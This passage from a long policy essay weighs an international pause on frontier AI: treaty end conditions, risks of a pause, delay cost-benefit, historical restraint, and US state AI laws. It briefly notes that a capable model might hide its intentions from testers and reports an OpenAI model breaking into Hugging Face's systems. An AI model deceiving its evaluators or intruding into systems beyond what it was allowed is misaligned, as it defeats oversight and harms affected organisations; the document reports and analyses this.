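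The rivals could share everything, but Carlsmith expects the leader's security agencies to resist giving up its lead in algorithms. They could also stop without any procedure for restarting, but the pause would then be less attractive to join and harder to end well. He suggests looking for a middle option, such as more neutral evaluators or AI tools that check a claim without revealing the information behind it, though nobody has shown that such tools would satisfy two suspicious governments.

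Plan A relies mostly on openness. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports openness because people could learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them. Openness would make a restart easier to approve, but it would also help secret projects. The plan therefore restricts progress in algorithms, which spread easily, and lets legal compute grow, since a secret project can't copy chips, though this makes the plan's collapse more dangerous.

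### Writing the end into the agreement

International treaties offer little guidance on when to lift a pause. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examined arms and environmental treaties, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Their exit provisions mostly cover withdrawal by a single country.

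Finke judges possible conditions for ending a pause by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have worked before. He gives the most weight to tracking the danger, then to governments' freedom.

A fixed term with a vote on renewal is clear and familiar, but the end date would not depend on whether AI has become safe. Companies that expected the pause to lapse could also spend its last year preparing to race. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments may refuse to be bound by scientists who weigh risks such as unemployment and extinction differently than they do. Signatories could instead ask the council to judge narrower questions, such as whether researchers can prove that a system meets stated safety requirements.

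Finke also wants countries to be able to withdraw after an extraordinary event, with four months' notice. His example is a country outside the agreement acquiring enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have just enough time to stay ahead. If construction gets faster, the notice period would have to shrink.

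He recommends combining these. The pause would run for a fixed period, during which an organisation founded on the first day would specify when development could safely continue. This postpones the hardest decision until people know more about the risks, but governments would have to sign before they know the conditions for ending the pause. It would help to agree at the start whether the pause ends or continues if the organisation misses its deadline.

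Carlsmith would replace a single pause with a series of checkpoints, each with its own safety standard. Finke likewise imagines raising the limit on training compute in steps. Rivals would then have to agree on approval many times, but each decision would carry less risk than lifting every restriction at once.

### Could a pause make things worse?

Opponents also say a pause would increase the danger it was meant to reduce. In 2023, critics argued that safety researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems and correcting their mistakes, so a pause would leave them studying models they already understood, with their theories about stronger ones untested. This argument has some force because much of the alignment work done before large language models now looks irrelevant.

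But this argument is mostly about when to pause. Like Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter, it has become weaker as models have become worth studying, and under Plan A the pause would start only once models were more capable still. Safety research could also continue during the pause, as it does in Gan's model. The returns from that research would probably diminish, and some problems may appear only in systems not yet built. That favours checkpoints over an indefinite halt, but it gives little reason to develop AI at full speed between checkpoints.

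A second worry is that a temporary pause would become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany ordered a three-month shutdown of some of its nuclear reactors, which became part of a complete phase-out of nuclear power. An AI pause could be even harder to lift if governments demanded proof of safety, because a capable model might hide its intentions from the people testing it. Workers might also want to keep the pause to protect their jobs.

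The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets no end date, so it is open to the objection that a pause could last forever. This objection applies less to a pause that lapses unless governments renew it, though they could keep renewing it. It is consistent to worry both that a pause would collapse and that it would last forever, because a pause could be easy for a great power to break and hard for everyone else to lift lawfully.

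Ending the pause might cause a sudden jump in capability. If the amount of computation a dollar buys kept doubling every two and a half years, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause. Developers could use all the extra computation at once when the pause ended. Raising the limits gradually would prevent this if the pause ended as planned, but not if a government withdrew early.

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that if Plan A's deal broke down, the compute in data centres built during the pause would make recursive self-improvement much faster. He compares these data centres to wooden structures put up inside a city to help people study an approaching fire. *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that the plan could be much worse than no deal if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether.

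The planners' reply is what Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's data centres if the deal collapsed. That might deter a breakout, but it would also add a risk of war to an agreement meant to reduce danger.

Limiting the growth of compute would be safer. Someone at Lightcone who worked on Plan A prefers this version and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. The limit would leave less compute to seize, though hidden projects would benefit more from better algorithms. The AI Futures Project considers this version competitive with the published plan.

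Of the ways a pause could backfire, Carlsmith worries most about concentrated power. A national regulator can stop a company without owning any AI, but there is no neutral world regulator, so international restraint might lead governments to merge their projects or let one dominant country enforce the rules. Either would give a few people control over both the most capable systems and everyone else's access to them. Independent oversight bodies and expiry dates would help. An unrestrained race could also concentrate power in a winning company or state, and a pause would give countries time to build checks against that. Which danger is greater depends on the pause's design, because freezing several competing developers in place is much less threatening than handing development to a single international project.

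### What a year of delay has to buy

Delay has drawbacks even if everyone complies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2026 that people alive today should usually want only a short pause, perhaps a few years at most. As Carlsmith explains, if safe superintelligence could greatly extend human life, everyone who dies during the pause loses that chance. Another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI enough to make up for those deaths. The case for waiting depends more on how quickly the risk falls than on how high it is at the start.

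A simple version of the calculation assumes that safe superintelligence would end the other dangers, and counts only the chance of reaching it. Let p be the risk from AI if developers proceed now, and b the yearly risk of dying from something else. Waiting a year raises that chance if it cuts p by more than b(1 − p)/(1 − b).

| Yearly background risk | Cut needed if AI risk is 20% | Cut needed if AI risk is 50% |
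|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Carlsmith: other existential catastrophes) | 0.08 points | 0.05 points |
| 0.75% (Carlsmith: average person's death) | 0.60 points | 0.38 points |
| 2.5% (Bostrom: average person's death) | 2.05 points | 1.28 points |

Bostrom gets 2.5% by assuming that people have 40 years left on average. Carlsmith thinks this is too high and instead divides about 60 million deaths a year by 8 billion people, which gives 0.75%. He also objects to counting only people alive today, since extinction would prevent future generations from existing. For civilisation as a whole, he uses the background risk of a catastrophe such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which he puts at 0.1% a year. He concludes that delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least some amount between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year.

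He thinks safety research could easily manage that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. The threshold would rise if the world became more dangerous during the pause, for instance because existing AI made biological weapons easier to build. His argument is also a reason not to demand near-certainty before a restart, because once the remaining risk is very low, another year can't reduce it by much.

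Gan's scenario shows how this could limit a pause. If both countries pause and do safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls to 27% with a one-year pause, 6.7% with two years, 2.3% with three and 1.5% with four. These figures are illustrative and assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other. Without that assumption, a two-year pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. With it, the third year cuts the risk by 4.4 percentage points, which is enough to justify the extra year even with Bostrom's death rate. The fourth year cuts it by 0.8 points, which is too little with Bostrom's death rate, barely enough with Carlsmith's, and easily enough if the aim is to protect future generations.

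## Has a valuable technology been held back before?

Some people reject limits on AI without considering practical questions about chips or inspectors, because they believe nobody has ever stopped a valuable technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated this idea precisely, and Anders Sandberg discusses it in *Differential Technology Development* as the "technology completion conjecture": unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

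Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, goes further and argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses (quoted in Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*). It accepts that governments have restrained nuclear power, but says they could do so only because coal, gas and dams can do the same job for nearly the same price. It thinks efforts to prevent a technology will fail if the technology offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage.

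Neither claim rules out delay. Bostrom's conjecture includes no timeline, so a 50-year delay would be consistent with it, and Mechanize concedes that governments may be able to delay a decisive technology or regulate its use. Even if both claims are right, they are arguments against a permanent halt and have little bearing on pacing or a pause.

### Technologies left on the shelf

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists about ten kinds of valuable technology that people seem to have pursued much more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. They include fracking, geoengineering and genetically modified food. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace also thinks that economic pressure is weaker than people suppose. Alexander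 Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time.

Her research group, AI Impacts, looks for what it calls resisted technological temptations. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* defines these as cases where concern about harm to others, or about ethics, overcame the incentive to go ahead. Jeffrey Heninger studied three of them for the group, and Rick Korzekwa summarised the results in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*:

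- Geoengineering could limit global warming, with benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and campaigners have prevented most of the research.
- Nuclear power spread from the 1950s, but Italy banned it and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected more than half of the country's electricity to be nuclear by 2000. The actual share was about a fifth.
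- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had already approved several.

Restraint can also lead to more restraint. Builders normally learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it, so the United States learned less about building reactors well because it built fewer of them. Similarly, opponents of geoengineering object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but they oppose the experiments that might show it.

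The legal scholar Matthijs Maas adds military examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Some of Maas's other examples are weaker. He attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of the time surely mattered more.

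It is hard to tell from a list whether people held back because of the danger or because the technology wasn't much good. This is easier to judge in five cases that have more documentation.

### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that they might create a germ that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, who had planned one of the worrying experiments himself, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest ones, and as far as anyone knows, they did.

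The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab, and a few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, issued formal guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. Companies were free to ignore the guidelines, though they generally said they would comply.

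Researchers were soon tempted to cut corners. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone an insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the results and started again. As time passed without the feared accidents, the NIH relaxed its rules, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

Asilomar is a good precedent for a short pause with a planned end, since scientists stopped for about seven months, worked out safety conditions and started again. It is a poor precedent for restraint between companies, because nobody was selling anything made by gene splicing in 1974. Homeland Security Newswire observes that scientific rivals sometimes hold back but commercial rivals rarely do, and gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus.

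### Cloned and edited babies

Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in February 1997. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of human babies. In 2005 the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration, and the United States never passed a federal ban. Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so the technical barriers can probably be overcome, but nobody has verifiably cloned a person.

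Grace finds it notable that countries have barely pursued cloning or genetic enhancement, which could make them more competitive, despite having no explicit agreement to hold back. Sandberg thinks cloning has barely been pursued because hardly anyone wants it. Fertility treatment already gives most couples who need help a child related to at least one of them.

Editing an embryo's genes has more obvious attractions, and He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, did break the rules against it. In November 2018 he announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Chinese guidelines already prohibited the procedure but carried no real penalties. A court sentenced He to three years in prison in December 2019 for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

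The authorities acted against He Jiankui only after the gene-edited girls were born, and they found out because he wanted the credit. A more discreet scientist might not have been caught. But no wave of imitators followed, probably because other scientists around the world condemned him and the technique was too unreliable to offer parents much.

### Missiles

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. It would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international authority, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was running. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological advantage. Chinese officials and newspapers made much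 the same complaint about Amodei's September essay.

The United States and the Soviet Union began to agree on limits after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 frightened them both. In 1963 they and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. In 1972 the SALT talks produced a five-year freeze on the number of missile launchers and a separate treaty on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming missiles. The ABM Treaty prohibited nationwide defences and let each side protect only two sites, later reduced to one. Both governments saw the military value of a working defence, but each feared that an enemy protected from retaliation might strike first.

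Each side used satellites to check on the other and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar in Siberia that violated the ABM Treaty. Six years later Moscow admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The launcher freeze had a bigger flaw, because it didn't count warheads and both countries responded by fitting several to each missile. Large cuts in warheads began only in the late 1980s. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has around 12,000 now.

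The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. It limited a weapon that both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted, before either had built it on a large scale. This makes it the most useful of the five cases for thinking about AI.

### Germ weapons

President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons were unreliable and added little for a country that already had nuclear ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors, opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975.

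The Soviet Union helped write the convention and broke it from the beginning. Around the time it took effect, the government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence was suspicious, but other governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. Russia acknowledged the programme in 1992.

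Some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could easily have proved that it wasn't cheating.

Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, they collapsed because of disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, which were harder to settle because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same equipment.

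The convention didn't stop one of the world's two most powerful states, which was a severe failure. But no country openly has a biological weapons programme today, and Sandberg thinks the taboo and general political agreement against these weapons still limit their spread.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap, seemingly safe chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. Two chemists warned in 1974 that they would damage the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. As the evidence and the alternatives improved, governments agreed that rich countries would stop almost all production by 1996. Poorer countries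 had until 2010 and received money to help them switch. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and eventually every country joined.

DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, resisted regulation for years but began to support it in 1986. In 1988 it promised to phase out CFCs. They brought in only around 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the replacements.

In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The gas could be detected even though the factories were hidden, because it mixes into air that anyone can sample.

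### How frontier AI compares

The table marks whether each feature that makes restraint easier was present. The marks are rough, and a feature can change over time.

| | Low military value | Few producers | Visible violations | Substitutes | Shared fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974–76 | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Safer experiments | Yes |
| Cloned and edited babies | Yes | No | Partly | Fertility treatment | Yes |
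| US–Soviet missiles | No | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes |
| Germ weapons | Disputed | No | No | Nuclear weapons | Partly |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after some years | Yes |
| Frontier AI | No | Yes, for now | Partly | For some uses | Partly |

Frontier AI seems most similar to missiles. Its military value is high, and a handful of companies in two countries do most of the development. Large computing clusters are fairly easy to find, though War on the Rocks points out that the same cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research and the military.

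AI software is more like encryption. Sandberg recounts how the American government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s with export controls, which largely failed because people could move algorithms and code so easily. AI developers need both chips and code, so a limit could work like a missile treaty as long as training depends on huge clusters, but become more like the encryption controls as better methods reduce the hardware needed.

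In the same way, the number of producers could stop being small. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that even a small cluster might be able to run a copy of a dangerous model. Nobody can copy a refrigerant over the internet.

Substitutes exist for much of what people want from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that a ban on more capable AI could leave today's chatbots and self-driving cars alone, and they favour exceptions for medical AI. This would meet medical needs better than military ones, since even a slightly better model may be very valuable against an enemy that has the older one. Washington and Beijing have both talked about keeping AI under human control, but neither has shown fear comparable to the alarm that followed the Cuban missile crisis.

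Maas, who wants people to take restraint seriously, concedes that AI lacks many of the conditions that helped restrain past technologies. Governments have found it easier to abandon technologies that take a long time to build, have no profitable uses along the way, belong to a single institution or repel the public. AI developers earn money from each generation of models and spend it on the next. Public aversion to AI has grown since Maas wrote in 2022, but so have the profits.

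In the missile case, the two governments capped or reduced their arsenals but did not give them up. The closest equivalent for AI is a limit on the pace of development or on capability. A permanent worldwide halt would go well beyond anything the two governments achieved.

### How much do the successes prove?

A sceptic can fairly object that people who collect examples of restraint look for successes, though Sandberg also lists failures. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely to please dairy farmers, but eventually gave up the ban. Recreational drugs remain widespread despite decades of worldwide effort to suppress them. Nobody has counted all the serious attempts to stop a technology, so the share that succeeded is unknown.

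The bias may also run the other way. Maas points out that people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they didn't, and that historians may later describe an abandoned technology as one that never would have worked. But if the records are this poor, we can't use them to say with confidence that the success rate of restraint is high or low. One well-documented case, regardless of how it was selected, is enough to refute the claim that restraint never happens, but even a hundred cases would not show that governments will restrain AI.

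In several cases, giving up the technology also meant losing little. Nixon kept his nuclear weapons, DuPont kept 98% of its revenue, and most parents never wanted to clone a child. Korzekwa has a similar doubt about the AI Impacts cases. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but no company or country would collect most of that, so it is unclear whether anyone resisted an incentive of $1 trillion or only $10 billion. AI companies expect to collect a large part of the value of AI. Unlike DuPont, OpenAI and Anthropic also have no other business to fall back on.

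None of the five technologies combined great military value with great commercial value. This is the sceptics' best point, and it leaves Mechanize's claim about decisive technologies largely unrefuted. Drago calls the claim unfalsifiable because Mechanize can always say that a technology nobody built must not have been decisive. That is a reasonable complaint about how Mechanize argues, but Drago doesn't offer a clear case of governments giving up something so powerful and so profitable. The ABM Treaty comes closest on the military side, but missile defences had no commercial market.

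People also evade bans, and Sandberg concludes that none of those he studied was fully effective. This was tolerable for CFCs because a few illegal factories do only a little damage. Korzekwa makes the same point about nuclear power, that someone worried about waste will think two plants are about twice as bad as one. But a single AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would not be enough. This objection is strongest against a permanent halt, since a short pause can work despite some evasion.

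The longest case of military restraint on these lists is Tokugawa Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms for more than two centuries, though some historians doubt that they gave up guns as completely as the story suggests. Maas counts this as an example of restraint, but it is also the case sceptics like best. Allan Dafoe, who leads Google DeepMind's work on frontier safety and governance, draws the opposite lesson from it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In 1853 an American naval officer, Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships and heavy cannon and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. Within a few decades the country had rebuilt itself along Western lines. Dafoe thinks that a new technology only creates an option, and that military and economic competition pushes everyone to take it.

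Japan could restrain itself as long as no stronger outsider arrived, and the sea kept outsiders away for a long time. If only one of the United States and China stopped developing AI, the other could soon become the stronger outsider, as Perry was to Japan. If both stopped, an outsider would have to start with the roughly one-tenth of the world's AI computing capacity that lies outside the two countries.

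## Are domestic rules as unworkable as their opponents say?

A country can regulate its own companies without a rival's consent or access to a rival's data centres. Its legislature can pass a law and see whether it works. Opponents of regulation have often predicted that companies would be unable to comply, but many of the laws passed anyway, so the predictions can be compared with what happened.

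### Cars after 1975

In 1970 the US Congress considered a Clean Air Act that would make carmakers cut the main pollutants from new cars by 90% within five years. Nobody had a device that could do this reliably. Lee Iacocca of Ford told Congress that the company could not keep producing cars after 1 January 1975 with "the technology as we know it today". The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970*, part of a campaigners' database of industry warnings, also quotes him calling the bill "a threat to the entire American economy". Congress passed it with one vote against.

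In Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, the law professor Ann Carlson describes how carmakers responded. They worked on the catalytic converter, which makes exhaust gases less harmful, but they also lobbied and sued to weaken or delay the law. An inventor had built a basic version of the converter in the 1950s. The government had already accused carmakers of conspiring for years to keep such devices off the market, and the case ended in a settlement.

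By the spring of 1973, every manufacturer was telling the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that catalysts were not ready. The agency's head, William Ruckelshaus, had refused to delay the standards, but an appeals court made him reconsider. *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works, 1973) records his second decision, which suspended the standards for a year and set interim limits at about half the 1974 levels. In California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, he set limits strict enough to require catalysts, so that manufacturers could learn to mass-produce them before having to do so nationwide. Ford and General Motors had conceded that a limited introduction was feasible.

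Catalytic converters appeared on 1975 models, and Ford kept making cars. However, Congress pushed the deadlines back, and according to EPA's *Timeline of Major Accomplishments in Transportation, Air Pollution, and Climate Change*, new cars first met the amended standards in 1981. A study for the California Air Resources Board found that the equipment was expensive, but car prices did not seem to reflect its full cost and sales fell only slightly. New cars today are about 99% cleaner than those of 1970.

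Iacocca was right about the technology of 1970, but he wrongly assumed that it would stay the same when the law gave his engineers a reason to change it. The carmakers' narrower claim, that 1975 was too soon, held up better, though they had spent part of the five years fighting the law instead of preparing for it.

Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls the Clean Air Act probably the most famous American example of "technology-forcing" law, which sets a standard that no existing technology can meet and leaves companies to work out how to meet it. In 1976 the Supreme Court let states enforce pollution limits on factories and power plants even where no feasible technology existed, so American courts don't automatically excuse a company because compliance is currently impossible. But Johnson points out that these laws came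 with a testing procedure. An inspector could run a car's engine and measure its exhaust in grams per mile, whereas nobody has an equally good test of whether an AI model is safe.

### What rules were expected to cost

When companies call a rule impossible, they often mean that it would cost too much. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared forecasts of the direct costs of 28 rules with later assessments of their actual costs. The forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for 3.

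This supports regulation less than it seems to. Some rules achieved less than expected, partly because some companies didn't comply. That lowered the rules' total cost, but it may have lowered their benefits too. For rules from the EPA and the federal workplace-safety agency, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too low about as often as they were too high. Forecasters consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits.

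Also, these forecasts came from regulators, while the loudest warnings usually come from companies. An earlier draft, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), describes a 1980 study that checked forecasts from both. The EPA's forecasts of spending on pollution equipment ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. In the most cited case, industry predicted that cutting sulphur dioxide would cost up to $1,500 a ton. By 1999, permits to emit a ton sold for about $150.

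Some costs were higher than expected. The Superfund programme, which Congress created to clean up Love Canal and a few other toxic waste sites, became very large. In several rules on hazardous waste, regulators left batteries and fluorescent lamps out of their estimates because they weren't sure the rules would apply to them. The rules did apply, and a later exemption saved an estimated $200 million. Rules for AI could also cost more than expected, since each new generation of models may bring dangers that require further testing.

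Official estimates also usually leave out discouraged investment and delayed innovation. AI companies complain about these costs more than any others, so the record can't show whether they are exaggerating them. The record covers only rules that governments adopted, and officials may have dropped the least workable ones early. Even so, it is a good reason to discount a company's claim that it cannot comply, especially if nobody has yet had a reason to try. Claims that a deadline is too short deserve more attention.

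### SB 1047 and the off switch

The same argument arose over AI in 2024, when California considered SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the June version of the bill, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would need a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and from 2028 it would need a certificate from an outside auditor.

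Opponents said developers couldn't comply with California's SB 1047, and their best-known objection concerned open models, which anyone can download and run. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, criticised the bill's "technically infeasible requirements". It said developers would have to be able to halt a model and everything derived from it, although they lose control of a model once others download it. Tech Policy Press' *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* noted that people had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in a month, and that no developer could recall all those files.

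Developers cannot shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded. But the bill's June text required them to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, and the committee said that downloaded models would not need a built-in kill switch. The AI Alliance had asked for duties limited to what developers control. The duty to shut down other people's copies had therefore either been removed or never applied as critics feared, yet the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's requirements were "perhaps impossible to comply with" for open-source AI.

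A second objection was that developers would have to promise perfect safety. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused". Eight members of Congress from California, quoted in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), called it "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes". The bill's June text required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, and the final version required "reasonable care". Surgeons and bridge engineers also have a legal duty of reasonable care, and it doesn't require them to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. The committee added that the risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to be doing.

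The AI Alliance also complained that an exemption for less dangerous models was "nearly impossible to meet", because almost any model could become hazardous if experts modified it. The committee proposed to remove this test by deleting the exemption altogether, although the AI Alliance had wanted the exemption to be easier to get.

The most serious criticism came from Democrats on the House Science Committee, who wrote that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations the bill relied on were "significantly underdeveloped". A duty of reasonable care is hard to apply if experts don't agree on what careful developers do, and an auditor can't certify much without an accepted test. Supporters could answer that a law would give people a reason to develop those tests, as the Clean Air Act gave carmakers a reason to develop catalytic converters. But Congress already knew how to measure exhaust in 1970,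 while California would have been trying to force developers to invent the tests as well as the technology.

In 2024, Amodei had mixed feelings about SB 1047 for a similar reason. He worried that detailed rules would create pointless work and miss the real dangers. Anthropic had found that requirements in its voluntary safety policy that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. A company can rewrite its policy in a few weeks, but a legislature may take years to amend a law.

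Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how people would use the models. Since the bill never took effect, nobody found out whether developers could have complied.

### What three states passed

California's next attempt, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. The Paypers reported in November that Governor Kathy Hochul had negotiated changes to RAISE that brought it much closer to California's law and removed the legislature's provision barring companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

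| | SB 1047 (June 2024 text) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Sent to the state | Published | Published |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
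| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of developing the model | $1 million | $1 million |

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists SB 53's other duties. Developers must protect employees who report serious risks. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. The law therefore covers some activity before a model's public release.

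Illinois went furthest with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, so nobody yet knows whether auditors can do the job.

Companies complied with SB 53 without obvious difficulty. The leading developers published their safety frameworks, and no exodus from California followed. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Opponents of SB 1047 had warned of damage to California's economy, but SB 53 is a poor test of that warning because legislators had already dropped almost everything that opponents called impossible. A developer can meet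 most of its duties under SB 53 by publishing documents it was already writing.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 stricter. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could lead them to break into other companies' systems. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face's systems the month before.

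### What enforcement has shown

Enforcing SB 53 depends partly on what developers write in their own frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Letting companies set their own standards is a weakness in the law, since a company can avoid a violation by promising less or writing vaguely.

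The fines are small too. The maximum is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. Only the attorney general can seek a fine, because the law doesn't let members of the public sue over a breach.

The Hugging Face break-in led California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to open an investigation in September. He then also demanded information about other cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He called the break-in "entirely foreseeable".

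California's lawsuit against OpenAI reportedly alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, under laws much older and broader than SB 53. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices. Those remedies could hurt OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine. OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem every major lab has found, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

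No court has ruled on the claims. If Bonta wins, a judge will have decided after the fact what counts as careful testing, which critics of SB 1047 said nobody could define in advance. Developers may then find general law less predictable than the statute they opposed.

Newsom has also moved partway back toward SB 1047. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that in 2026 he signed two bills to strengthen safeguards on AI systems and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. Such research makes sense for models that run on a developer's own servers, but as critics said in 2024, the switch would do nothing about copies that other people have downloaded.

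### Europe's missing standards

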